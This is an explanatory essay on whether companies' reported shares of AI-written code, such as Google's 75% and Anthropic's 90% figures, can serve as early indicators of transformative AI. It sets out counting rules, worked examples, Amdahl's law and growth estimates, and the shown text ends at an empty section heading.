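# Company disclosures of AI's share of output as an early indicator of transformative AI

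## What companies report about AI's share of their work, and what it might forecast

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which human developers then review. The figure had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Many companies now report similar figures in annual reports, investor calls and survey answers, and AI developers do so in accounts of their own research. Job advertisements provide indirect evidence of AI's share of work. Forecasters watch this evidence for early signs of transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Official statistics on output and employment would also show such a change, but probably late.

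AI's share of new code at Google tripled in about eighteen months to 75%, from which a forecaster can conclude that the company's engineers have quickly changed how they work. Pichai said that engineers used to write prompts for AI to complete and now supervise teams of autonomous AI programs, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The 75% figure doesn't measure how much software Google now makes, how good that software is or how many people the company needs. Because a share cannot pass 100%, this one can grow by only a third more, and the series will flatten whether or not anything transformative is happening.

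### What would count as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it "roughly and conceptually" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately left open how closely the AI would resemble a human mind, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities if its effects were large enough.

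Because that leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer definition with three tests, any one of which is sufficient. AI would meet the first if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drove such a transition. It would meet the second if it could perform, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. It would meet the third if an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of such a transition. Because the first two tests concern what AI is capable of, it might meet them well before anyone saw the economy change.

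Open Philanthropy later found that readers tend to take "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than it intended, perhaps because of all the talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. AI that changed office work as much as the spreadsheet changed accounting would fall far short of that scale.

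Even so, *comparable to the industrial revolution* is hard to check against data, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticizes this definition and its rivals for that reason. A growth rate is easier to check. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, credits a draft report by Ajeya Cotra with defining transformative AI as AI that drives growth in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Davidson himself defines "explosive growth" as anything above 30%. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in under three years at 30%.

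*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) states the condition more precisely: a year's output must exceed 130% of the highest output in any earlier year. Comparing with the previous peak excludes recoveries from disasters. Suppose a catastrophe cut world output from a peak of 100 to 60, and output rose to 90 the next year. That would be 50% growth, but it wouldn't meet the condition because output would still be below 130.

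Davidson considers explosive growth this century plausible but far from certain. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so a further jump would fit the long pattern. But output per head in the richest economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year since 1900, and the experts in a survey Davidson consulted all thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average below 5% a year to 2100.

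Faster economic growth may also come too late to serve as a warning. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and argues that it could come years before output accelerates. Kokotajlo cites European empire as a precedent. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo also quotes a fuller version of Cotra's definition, which assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. Real firms adopt AI more slowly, and company figures are useful partly because they track how widely firms actually use it.

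### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify statistics by whether they turn before, with or after the economy. *Description of Components* describes the indexes that the Conference Board, a business research organisation, publishes for the United States. Building permits are a leading indicator because they signal construction, which typically moves ahead of most other production. The number of people on company payrolls is a coincident indicator because it reflects hiring and firing as they happen. The average length of unemployment is a lagging indicator because many people who lost jobs in a recession are still looking for work after the recovery begins.

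A leading indicator is a measure that reliably changes before the outcome it is used to forecast, which is a demanding standard. The Conference Board's leading index anticipates turning points by around seven months, according to *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November*. However, the organisation's *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project* warns that the index's timing has been irregular and that false signals are inevitable. As a sign of recession, The Conference Board prefers a drop of about 2.5% together with declines in most of the index's ten components, though it calls even that imperfect. It rejects the popular rule that three falls in a row mean a recession.

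That index can be checked against past recessions. Transformative AI has never arrived, so no one can count how often a rising AI share came first. Researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether the figures move before productivity or employment does. Beyond that, the case for AI share as a leading indicator has to rest on a mechanism. The case for permits partly rests on one, since builders generally need a permit before they can build. The mechanism also has to be selective, because a measure that climbs just as steeply during ordinary technological change is a poor warning of transformative AI. For example, the share of business documents that people wrote on computers went from almost none to almost all in the late twentieth century, and world growth did not explode.

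One alternative to early indicators is to track the outcome itself. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses 12 direct measures of economic impact, chosen over "more leading, speculative indicators", and finds no decisive evidence of a takeoff. Such measures are more reliable, but they would confirm explosive growth only after it had begun to show.

### Adoption, AI share, uplift and economic effect

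Discussions of company figures often confuse four things: adoption, AI share, uplift and economic effect. An insurer that buys an AI service for its claims department, for example, has adopted AI. If AI drafts 60% of the department's letters to customers a year later, that figure is an AI share, which is meaningful only because it has a unit (letters) and a total (all the department's letters to customers). Uplift is how much more the claims staff get done with AI than they would without it. They might settle 8% more claims a week, or no more at all if checking the drafts takes up the time saved. An economic effect appears when premiums fall, the insurer employs fewer clerks, or it handles more business at the same cost.

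Google's announcement included both an AI share, the 75%, and a claim about uplift. Pichai said that AI agents and engineers had completed a complex code migration (moving existing software to a new technical basis) six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. This claim covers a single task, and Semafor called such time claims "pretty impossible to fact-check". The same article relays a report that the social media company Snap reached 65% AI-generated code and immediately cut its planned headcount. The cut would be an economic effect if AI was the reason, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

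A firm can measure its AI share using its own software. Uplift is harder to measure because it requires knowing what the same people would have done without AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together on matching tasks, but acknowledges that recruiting skilled participants makes this expensive. Asking staff how much faster they think AI makes them is cheaper but less objective.

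Many firms can use AI while few report gaining from it. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* cites a survey of about six thousand executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 78% of US firms used at least one AI-related technology, but about 90% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Only around 40% expected no effect over the next three. Adoption figures alone would have suggested a much larger effect than the executives reported.

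### Two routes, and whose figures would move first

People who expect transformative AI disagree about where it would begin. One view is that AI would spread through ordinary firms, job by job. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for this view using the sources of past growth. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and formal private and public research and development (R&D) accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth. Around half came from capital deepening (more equipment and buildings per worker). The US also spends about twenty times more on labour overall than on research labour. Whoever owns AI that can do human work would therefore earn the most by using it in ordinary jobs.

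Research is also harder to automate completely than it looks. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only 6 of 14 tasks on an official list for medical scientists. The rest require laboratory work, special equipment or long coordination with other people. AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, so the public would live through several disruptive waves of automation before growth took off. Epoch AI used GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, to extend the exercise to 12 research occupations. Models reason far better now, but tasks such as preparing tissue samples still require physical work.

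The rival view starts from the fact that AI research needs no tissue samples. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Epoch AI, describes the narrative that receives most attention as an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". Chan and colleagues describe a mechanism in which AI systems find software improvements that produce more capable AI, which finds further improvements. Many copies can work in parallel, day and night, as long as there is computing power to run them. The effects would reach ordinary firms later.

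The dispute is largely about how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow AI research. Epoch AI accepts that if researchers' effort were the only input, a self-sustaining loop of software improvement would be about as likely as not. But researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and more thinking may not make up for a shortage of it. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7; a value below 1 means that extra amounts of one input compensate poorly for a lack of the other. Epoch AI calculates that if ideas and experiments combine in the same way, the acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself, so the question remains open. Chan and colleagues likewise expect limits on computing power to dampen the effect,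 but still find some speed-up plausible.

The two routes would show up first at different companies. If AI spreads through ordinary work, the first changes should appear in figures from employers such as banks, insurers, retailers and call centres. More of them would report using AI for core tasks, and they would then advertise fewer of the jobs it can do. With so many firms involved, this would be hard to hide. If the change comes first in AI research, the early signs would be inside a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an insurer's figures might barely change until late. Kokotajlo also raises the possibility that rival powers hoard their best AI, so that output does not accelerate even though the technology could accelerate it.

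Chan and colleagues list 14 measures that developers could usefully report, including spending on computing power as a percentage of all AI R&D spending, the number of human researchers and how those researchers divide their time. They want several measures reported together because each can mislead. Existing tests of AI ability, for instance, focus heavily on software engineering and neglect the choice of which ideas to pursue. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes breaking an AI researcher's job into fine-grained tasks, as the US occupational database O\*NET does for other jobs, and tracking the fraction that AI has taken over, which would give AI's share a well-defined total. Commercial secrecy is the obstacle. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might share some measures only with auditors or governments, in which case the public would never see the earliest signs.

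Google belongs to both groups because it employs many ordinary software engineers and also owns Google DeepMind. Its 75% figure covers the company's new code without separating the two. The figure could rise because staff hand over routine maintenance of old products to AI, or because AI is doing more of the work of building the next AI model, and these would have very different implications.

### Where the figures come from

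The evidence comes from six kinds of source. The important filings are the 10-K, the annual report that US listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the S-1, which a company files before selling shares to the US public. Both are subject to rules on disclosing material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important. On an earnings call, executives present the quarter's results and answer analysts' questions.

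| Source | Who produces it | How often | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code counts | Software companies, from their own tools | When the company chooses | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Developers' research reports | AI developers, about their own staff and models | Irregularly | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Filings | Listed companies, and companies about to sell shares | 10-K yearly; S-1 before a share sale | SEC staff review some filings; auditors examine the accounts, seldom claims about AI use |
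| Earnings calls | Executives of listed companies | Quarterly | Nobody beforehand; analysts can challenge, and fraud law applies |
| Job advertisements | Employers write them; data firms such as Lightcast and Revelio compile them | Continuously | Data firms clean the records; nobody confirms that each advertisement led to a hire |
| Surveys | Statistical agencies, academics and polling firms | From every two weeks to once a year or less | Agencies test their questions; they rarely verify a firm's answer |

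Survey answers can change with the wording even when the questions have been tested. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau changed its fortnightly business survey to ask about AI use in "any business function" rather than in producing goods and services. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17%, according to Goldschlag. Across the sources Goldschlag compares, estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%.

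## How the share of code written by AI is counted

Code counts come from software records rather than survey answers, but someone still has to decide which lines count as AI's and what total to divide them by. Companies rarely publish those decisions. Goldman (2025) reported in *The new CEO flex* that spokespeople for Google, Microsoft and Salesforce declined to give any details of how they calculated their figures or defined the work they credited to AI. It makes a large difference whether Google's percentage referred to lines that AI had suggested, lines that engineers had committed (saved to the project's records) or lines that had reached production (the software that customers use), but Goldman couldn't tell which.

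### From the editor to the percentage

Engineers write code in a program called an editor. An AI assistant built into the editor proposes the next few words or lines, and the engineer presses a key to accept them. The assistant can log how many characters the engineer accepted and how many they typed by hand. The simplest AI share is the number of accepted characters divided by the total accepted and typed. This crude measure overstates AI's share if the engineer accepts ten lines and then deletes seven, because the log still shows ten accepted lines unless the company checks again later. It also misses code that the engineer copies from a chatbot in another window, because the editor records a paste but can't trace its source.

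A coding agent is an AI program that takes a request in words, edits the files itself and runs the code to test it. There is no suggestion for anyone to accept, so its code is counted in other ways. The company can log what the agent wrote, or the agent can label each commit, the saved batch of edits that goes into the project's records. A label covers the whole batch, so if an engineer rewrote a third of it by hand, that third still counts as AI-written, and if the engineer deletes the label, none of the batch counts as AI-written.

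The engineer then submits one or more commits as a proposed change, known as a pull request. Colleagues or an automated reviewer read it and ask for changes before someone merges it into the shared codebase. The code can change a great deal during review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how one pull request from the team that builds Anthropic's coding agent went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A company that counts lines at the merge counts only the final version, while one that adds up every commit may count the same passage again each time the agent rewrites it.

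Merged code doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote each line. The project's records show which account saved the line, but that is usually an engineer's account in both cases. Attribution software therefore has to match merged lines against logs from editors and agents, and someone has to set a rule for partial matches. If an engineer renames a variable in an AI-written line, or a formatting tool splits the line in two, a rule that requires identical text would stop counting it as AI-written, while a looser rule would still count it.

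A company must also decide which code to count in the total. Ordinary software tools, rather than people or AI models, generate many of the files in a codebase. One tool might turn the description of a database into thousands of lines of code for reading it. Engineers also write scripts, which are short programs for a single job such as cleaning up a data file, and experimental code that may never reach production. Including auto-generated files in the total lowers AI's share. Including scripts and experiments raises it if engineers use AI more readily for them than for production code.

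### One month of code, three shares

A hypothetical small company makes payroll software. In one month, its engineers type 300 lines of production code and accept another 100 from the AI assistant in their editors. A coding agent writes 300 more, and a tool that doesn't use AI generates 300 from the description of the database. The company merges all 1,000 lines. Outside production, the agent writes 500 lines of scripts and the engineers write 100.

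| Code written in the month | Lines | Rule 1: agent's lines, out of all merged lines | Rule 2: all AI lines, without auto-generated files | Rule 3: as rule 2, with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by engineers | 300 | Other | Other | Other |
| Accepted suggestions | 100 | Other | AI | AI |
| Agent's production code | 300 | AI | AI | AI |
| Auto-generated files | 300 | Other | Left out | Left out |
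| Agent's scripts | 500 | Left out | Left out | AI |
| Engineers' scripts | 100 | Left out | Left out | Other |
| **AI share** | | **300 of 1,000 = 30%** | **400 of 700 = 57%** | **900 of 1,300 = 69%** |

The company could honestly describe any of these three percentages as the share of its code that AI writes. If it reported 30% one year and 69% the next, it would look to an outsider like rapid automation, even if nobody at the company had changed how they worked.

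A single mechanical job can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent renames a function that appears in 2,000 places, and each renamed line counts as a new line. Under rule 1 the share rises from 30% to 77%, because the agent is now credited with 2,300 of the 3,000 merged lines. Large companies do a lot of this sort of work. The sixfold speed-up that Google announced in April 2026 was for a code migration. Three months later, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that a team working on the Chrome browser was using AI to refactor code (reorganise it without changing what it does) and was on track to finish a two-year project in three months.

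### What Google and Microsoft have reported

Pichai gave Google's first figure, over 25% of new code, on the October 2024 earnings call, according to McKenna's *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (2024). In April 2025 he put the share of code at over 30%, according to Goldman. On the earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that "About 50% of our code is written by coding agents" and that engineers then review it. Computer Weekly's *Half of Google's software development now AI-generated* overstated her remark in its headline, since developing software involves much more than writing code. In April 2026 Pichai put the share of new code at 75%.

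These statements don't all describe the same fraction. Ashkenazi almost certainly meant new code when she said "our code", although the literal meaning includes everything Google has written since the 1990s. The Decoder also assumes she meant new code when it puts the 50% in the same series. Her phrase "coding agents" is harder to interpret. Pichai had spoken of code that AI generates, which could include suggestions that engineers accept in their editors. If Ashkenazi was leaving those out, Google had switched to a stricter rule and AI's share had grown faster than the series shows. If she was using "agents" loosely, the rule may not have changed. The difference matters to a forecaster because an agent takes over far more of an engineer's job than autocomplete does.

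In his July 2026 remarks to investors, Pichai gave no new figure for the share of code written by AI. He instead cited the Chrome example, which is about the speed of one project that Google chose.

Microsoft's figure is older and less precise. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the company's code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cited the remark the following January but gave the figure as "about 30%". The wide original range suggests either that the share varied a lot between projects or that Microsoft wasn't measuring it precisely. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was vaguer still, saying that AI did up to 50% of all work at the company. His examples included help with writing the corporate plan, which has no obvious unit of measurement in common with code.

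Researchers can also estimate AI's share from outside the companies. Nolan describes a study, published in *Science* in January 2026, of code in the programming language Python on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study found that AI had written about 29% of the functions (named blocks of code that each do one task) in the United States and a smaller share in other countries. Because the study used code on GitHub, no company chose the counting rule. However, this code isn't a sample of the code written inside Microsoft or Google, and the study counted functions rather than lines, so the closeness of 29% to Microsoft's figure may be a coincidence.

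### Why Anthropic has several figures

Anthropic has given more figures than either of the other two companies, and they vary with the speaker and what was being counted. The most carefully explained figure is in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how far the company has automated its own work. The latest company-wide figure is in the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) examines that filing. Claude is Anthropic's AI model, and Claude Code is the coding agent built on it.

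| Period | Claude's share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | Anthropic |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Code across the company, according to the head of Claude Code | Nolan |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Code across the company, according to a spokesperson | Nolan |
| January 2026 | About 90% | Claude Code's own code | Nolan |
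| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and traced to Claude | Anthropic |
| By June 2026 | 90% or more | Leaders' estimate, including scripts and experimental code | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Code contributions" across the company | Montoro |
| October 2026 | Roughly 90% | Code of the Claude Code team | InfoQ |

The January figure for Claude's company-wide share, nearly 100%, was probably too high, so the apparent fall to 80% in May and the later recovery may not be real. The figure came from Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code and had not written any code by hand for more than two months. His experience was probably a poor guide to the rest of the company, and the spokesperson's range was lower and wider. The share for Claude Code's own codebase hardly changed between January and October, although Anthropic's models improved greatly. Either the remaining tenth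 of the code is hard to hand over to Claude or much of it is code that nobody writes by hand.

Anthropic explains the gap between its two mid-2026 figures in a footnote. The lower figure is the share of lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude, and Anthropic considers it conservative for two reasons. The attribution pipeline misses some lines that Claude wrote, which makes the numerator too small. The lines not credited to Claude also include auto-generated code and other material that people didn't write by hand, which inflates the denominator.

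Anthropic doesn't say how large either effect is, but a hypothetical example shows how much they could matter. Suppose that out of every 100 merged lines, the company traces 80 to Claude, Claude wrote another 4 that the company missed, and ordinary tools generated 10. Engineers then typed the remaining 6, and Claude wrote 84 of the 90 lines that came from either Claude or a person, or 93%. In this example, a reader who took "over 80%" to mean that people typed nearly a fifth of the code would overestimate their share by a factor of about three.

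The leaders' estimate of 90% or more also counts scripts and experimental code. Both numbers were in the same document, so news outlets could choose which to report. The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder ran *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

The S-1 is less precise than the footnote. Montoro points out that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" in the filing, so it could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also doesn't disclose how much of the generated code reaches production without human corrections, and it warns investors that it calculates several of its operating metrics from internal data that no third party has verified. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the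 prospectus's accuracy. The rise from over 80% in May to over 90% in September may therefore be real, or Anthropic may have moved from the narrow count to something like its leaders' wider one. News coverage soon dropped the word "contributions". Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), for example, says in its headline that Claude already writes 90% of Anthropic's code.

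### Did AI code replace human code or add to it?

Anthropic also publishes how much code each engineer produces, so readers can check the share against the volume. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, it wrote 6.4 times the 2024 amount, and people and ordinary tools produced the other 1.6 times. Claude's share was more than 80%, so the rest was less than 1.6 times the 2024 amount. In general, if code per engineer has grown by a factor *G* and AI's share is *s*, all other sources produce *G* × (1 − *s*) times the starting amount.

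Claude's share was still in the low single digits at the start of 2025, so it wrote almost none of the 2024 unit. The code not written by Claude may therefore have grown by as much as 60%, or it may have shrunk. It would be exactly 1 unit if Claude's true share were 87.5%, and less if the share were higher. An attribution error of a few percentage points can thus change whether engineers seem to be writing more or less code than before.

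Even if engineers had stopped writing code altogether, Claude's output would have replaced 1 unit of their work and added 7. Most of Claude's code is code that Anthropic didn't produce at all in 2024. The company's own examples include exploratory tools and clean-up work that staff had long put off. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing the job estimated that a person would have needed four years. Reading "80% of code" as "80% of the engineers' old work" would therefore lead to a bad misjudgment of how many engineers Anthropic could do without.

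Something similar seems to be happening elsewhere. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about 1 billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. Commits can be any size, so the amount of code may have grown more or less than that.

Anthropic states in its S-1 that code contributed per engineer per day averaged more than 45 times the 2024 level in the three months to the end of September.

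| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day (2024 = 1) | 8 | 45 |
| Claude's share | 80% (May) | 90% (September) |
| Claude's code | 6.4 | 40.5 |
| All other code | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Claude's share if other code had stayed at 1 | 87.5% | 97.8% |

Engineers are very unlikely to be typing four and a half times as much code as in 2024. In the same filing, Anthropic says they increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing line by line. If they still typed as much as in 2024, they would account for 1 of the 4.5 units, leaving 3.5 from other sources. Some of that is probably Claude's work that the attribution software missed, and some is probably auto-generated code, which tends to grow with the code around it. For example, when Claude adds a table to a database, an ordinary tool may generate hundreds of lines of related code. Both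 of Anthropic's numbers are also minimums, so Claude's true share could be nearer 98%, which would bring the remaining code down to the 2024 level. But a company about to sell shares would have had good reason to publish the higher number if it had one.

If the figures of 8 and 45 are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Better models may account for part of that rise. But the June report measures code that engineers merged, while the S-1 measures code that they contributed, which might include work that never reached production. The June figure also describes a typical engineer, while the S-1 gives an average. If "typical" means the median, the two can differ widely, because a few people running dozens of agents at once would raise the average without changing the median. The two figures can't be treated as one trend without knowing which of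 these things changed. Anthropic believes that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Google's figures don't allow this check, because they don't include the total volume of code. When AI's share of new code rose from 25% to 75%, the share from other sources fell from three quarters to one quarter. If engineers kept writing as much as before, Google's total output of code must have tripled. If total output stayed the same, engineers now write only a third of what they did in 2024. The published shares fit both cases equally well, but the two cases would have very different effects on how many staff Google needs.

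### Lines written and changes steered

Google DeepMind has published a figure that comes closer to measuring how independently AI works. In October 2026 it reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Decrypt covered it in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

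The two halves of that finding are compatible because they are measured in different units. Suppose an engineer describes a bug to an agent, the agent writes a forty-line fix, and the engineer sends the fix back once because it solves the wrong problem. AI wrote all forty lines, but the change still needed a human. The same could be true of the payroll company. If its 1,000 merged lines arrived in 20 changes and the agent completed 2 of them unaided, 90% of its changes needed a person, while AI's share of lines was between 30% and 57%, depending on the counting rule.

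The share of changes is more informative than the share of lines for forecasting AI research automation. The self-improvement loop that Chan and colleagues describe can't run continuously if nearly nine in ten changes have to wait for a person. The share of changes also has more room to rise. AI's unaided share at Google DeepMind was about 12% and could increase eightfold, while the share of lines at the leading developers is already close to 100%. A steep rise from 12% would be evidence that people were leaving the process, but a rise from 90% to 95% of lines would not.

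Counting changes also has weaknesses, because a one-line correction counts as much as a new feature and agents can split their work into many small changes. Cherny submitted 22 pull requests on one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude, and a few people working like that could shift a company's average. The 88% figure also depends on what counts as steering. If writing the original request counts, the figure could stay high even after AI had taken over everything that follows the request. If only later corrections count, it could fall quickly while people still chose every task.

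## Why a large AI share can mean a small gain in output

Engineers spend much of their week on things other than writing code, so a company whose AI writes most of its code may get only slightly more done than before. Amdahl (1967) used similar reasoning to argue against computers that use many processors side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers ran were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Even if designers cut that overhead by half or more, extra processors could make the machine at most five to seven times faster. Engineers now write this argument as a formula called Amdahl's law, which also applies to a working week.

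### The speed limit on a single job

Suppose a job takes *T* hours. AI takes over a fraction *a* of that time and does that part *k* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The untouched part still needs (1 − *a*) × *T* hours, and AI's part now needs *a* × *T* / *k*. Dividing the old time by the new time cancels *T*:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

If an engineer spends 14 hours of a 40-hour week (35%) on coding, and AI does 80% of that coding ten times faster, then *a* is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, or 11.2 hours, which AI cuts to 1.12. The other 28.8 hours don't change, so the week's work takes just under 30 hours, a speed-up of about 1.34. Even if AI were infinitely fast, the speed-up would be only about 1.39, because the engineer would still need the 28.8 hours. If the engineer also spent three hours a week checking AI's code, the original speed-up would fall from 1.34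 to 1.22.

How much time coding really takes depends on who is asking and what they count. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft, who spent about 11% of their week coding, slightly less than they spent on communication and meetings. The survey coincided with a security drive that may have distorted the week. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that put the figure at 16%, and another that puts it above 60% by including related work such as debugging. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated 29% for writing code alone. If AI takes over 80% of coding time in each case, the speed-ups are:

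| Coding as a share of the week | *a* | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.088 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 16% | 0.128 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 35% | 0.28 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 1.76 | 1.92 |

The 80% in these calculations is a share of coding time, but companies usually publish a share of lines of code. If AI writes the easiest 80% of the lines, and those lines used to take only half of the coding time, the engineer who spends 35% of the week coding speeds up by a factor of 1.19 instead of 1.34.

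Amdahl's law also assumes that each step of work waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the formula to AI-written hardware designs, points out that people on real projects work in parallel, and that finishing a step early with AI saves no time if the output then waits for a scheduled review. The paper presents its calculation as an argument against a faulty extrapolation, "not against broad AI productivity gains".

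The classic objection to Amdahl's law is that people take on more work when their tools improve. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three scientific programs running on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of each program was sequential, so Amdahl's formula would have allowed speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's team achieved more than 1,000, because scientists with a faster machine ran larger and finer simulations and the sequential part hardly grew.

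An engineer could do the same by continuing to spend 11.2 hours a week on AI-assisted coding. At ten times the speed, those hours produce code that used to take 112 hours. Adding the other 28.8 hours gives 140.8 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, or 3.5 times as much. This assumes that the time needed for design, meetings and review doesn't grow with the amount of code. If it grows in proportion, the gain is again 1.34 times. The calculation also values the extra code at what it would once have cost, which is too high, because the company could have paid people to write that code before and chose not to. Much of the extra code at Anthropic is probably of this kind.

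### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists do a similar calculation for the whole economy, using money instead of hours. They rely on Hulten's theorem (1978), under which the gain in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) from small improvements is roughly the affected tasks' share of costs multiplied by the percentage cost saving on those tasks. If tasks worth 5% of GDP become 20% cheaper, the saving frees resources worth 1% of GDP for other uses.

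The best-known application to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated as a working paper in 2024 and multiplies four numbers together. In reply, *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used the same formula with different inputs and got an answer about ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
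| Part of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** |
| **Gain per year, in percentage points** | **0.07** | **0.68** |

Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) that used the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that this amounts to assuming AI will get no cheaper for a decade. They chose 50% because computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year. Their 60% comes from researchers who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of the individual tasks. For the labour saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, with gains of 40% for analysts and 14% for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers gained 56%, and used the customer service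 staff's higher long-run gain. With plausible inputs, their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu chose low numbers because, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, most of the evidence on savings came from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and he expected smaller savings from complex tasks that depend on context. That was a fair reading of experiments from 2023, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do now, so his inputs are much more outdated than his formula.

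Later estimates are mostly higher. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* estimates a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, after allowing for likely adoption rates and for how industries buy from one another. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, used Claude to estimate how much time it saved in 100,000 conversations, and the average was 80%. If every US employer adopted the AI of that time over ten years, this would add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth and 1.1 to total factor productivity growth. The estimate ignores the time people spend checking Claude's work outside the chat. Two months later, Anthropic roughly halved the estimate to allow for tasks at which Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

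When savings are this large, the estimated gain depends heavily on whether the formula uses the rise in productivity or the saving in time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies Acemoglu's 19.9% of tasks by a 175% rise in productivity and the 57% labour share, for a gain of about 20% over ten years. But a worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour still needs 36% of the old time for each task, a saving of 64%. With 64% in place of 175%, the formula gives a gain of only about 7%.

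Anthropic's method uses logarithms, so an 80% time saving becomes a 161% gain. This is correct if people keep spending the same amount on a task after it becomes cheap, and so buy five times as much of it. If they want only as much of it as before, the gain is just the 80% saving. The economic effect of very capable AI therefore depends heavily on how spending on a task changes once AI makes it cheap.

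### Most of the tasks, little of the cost

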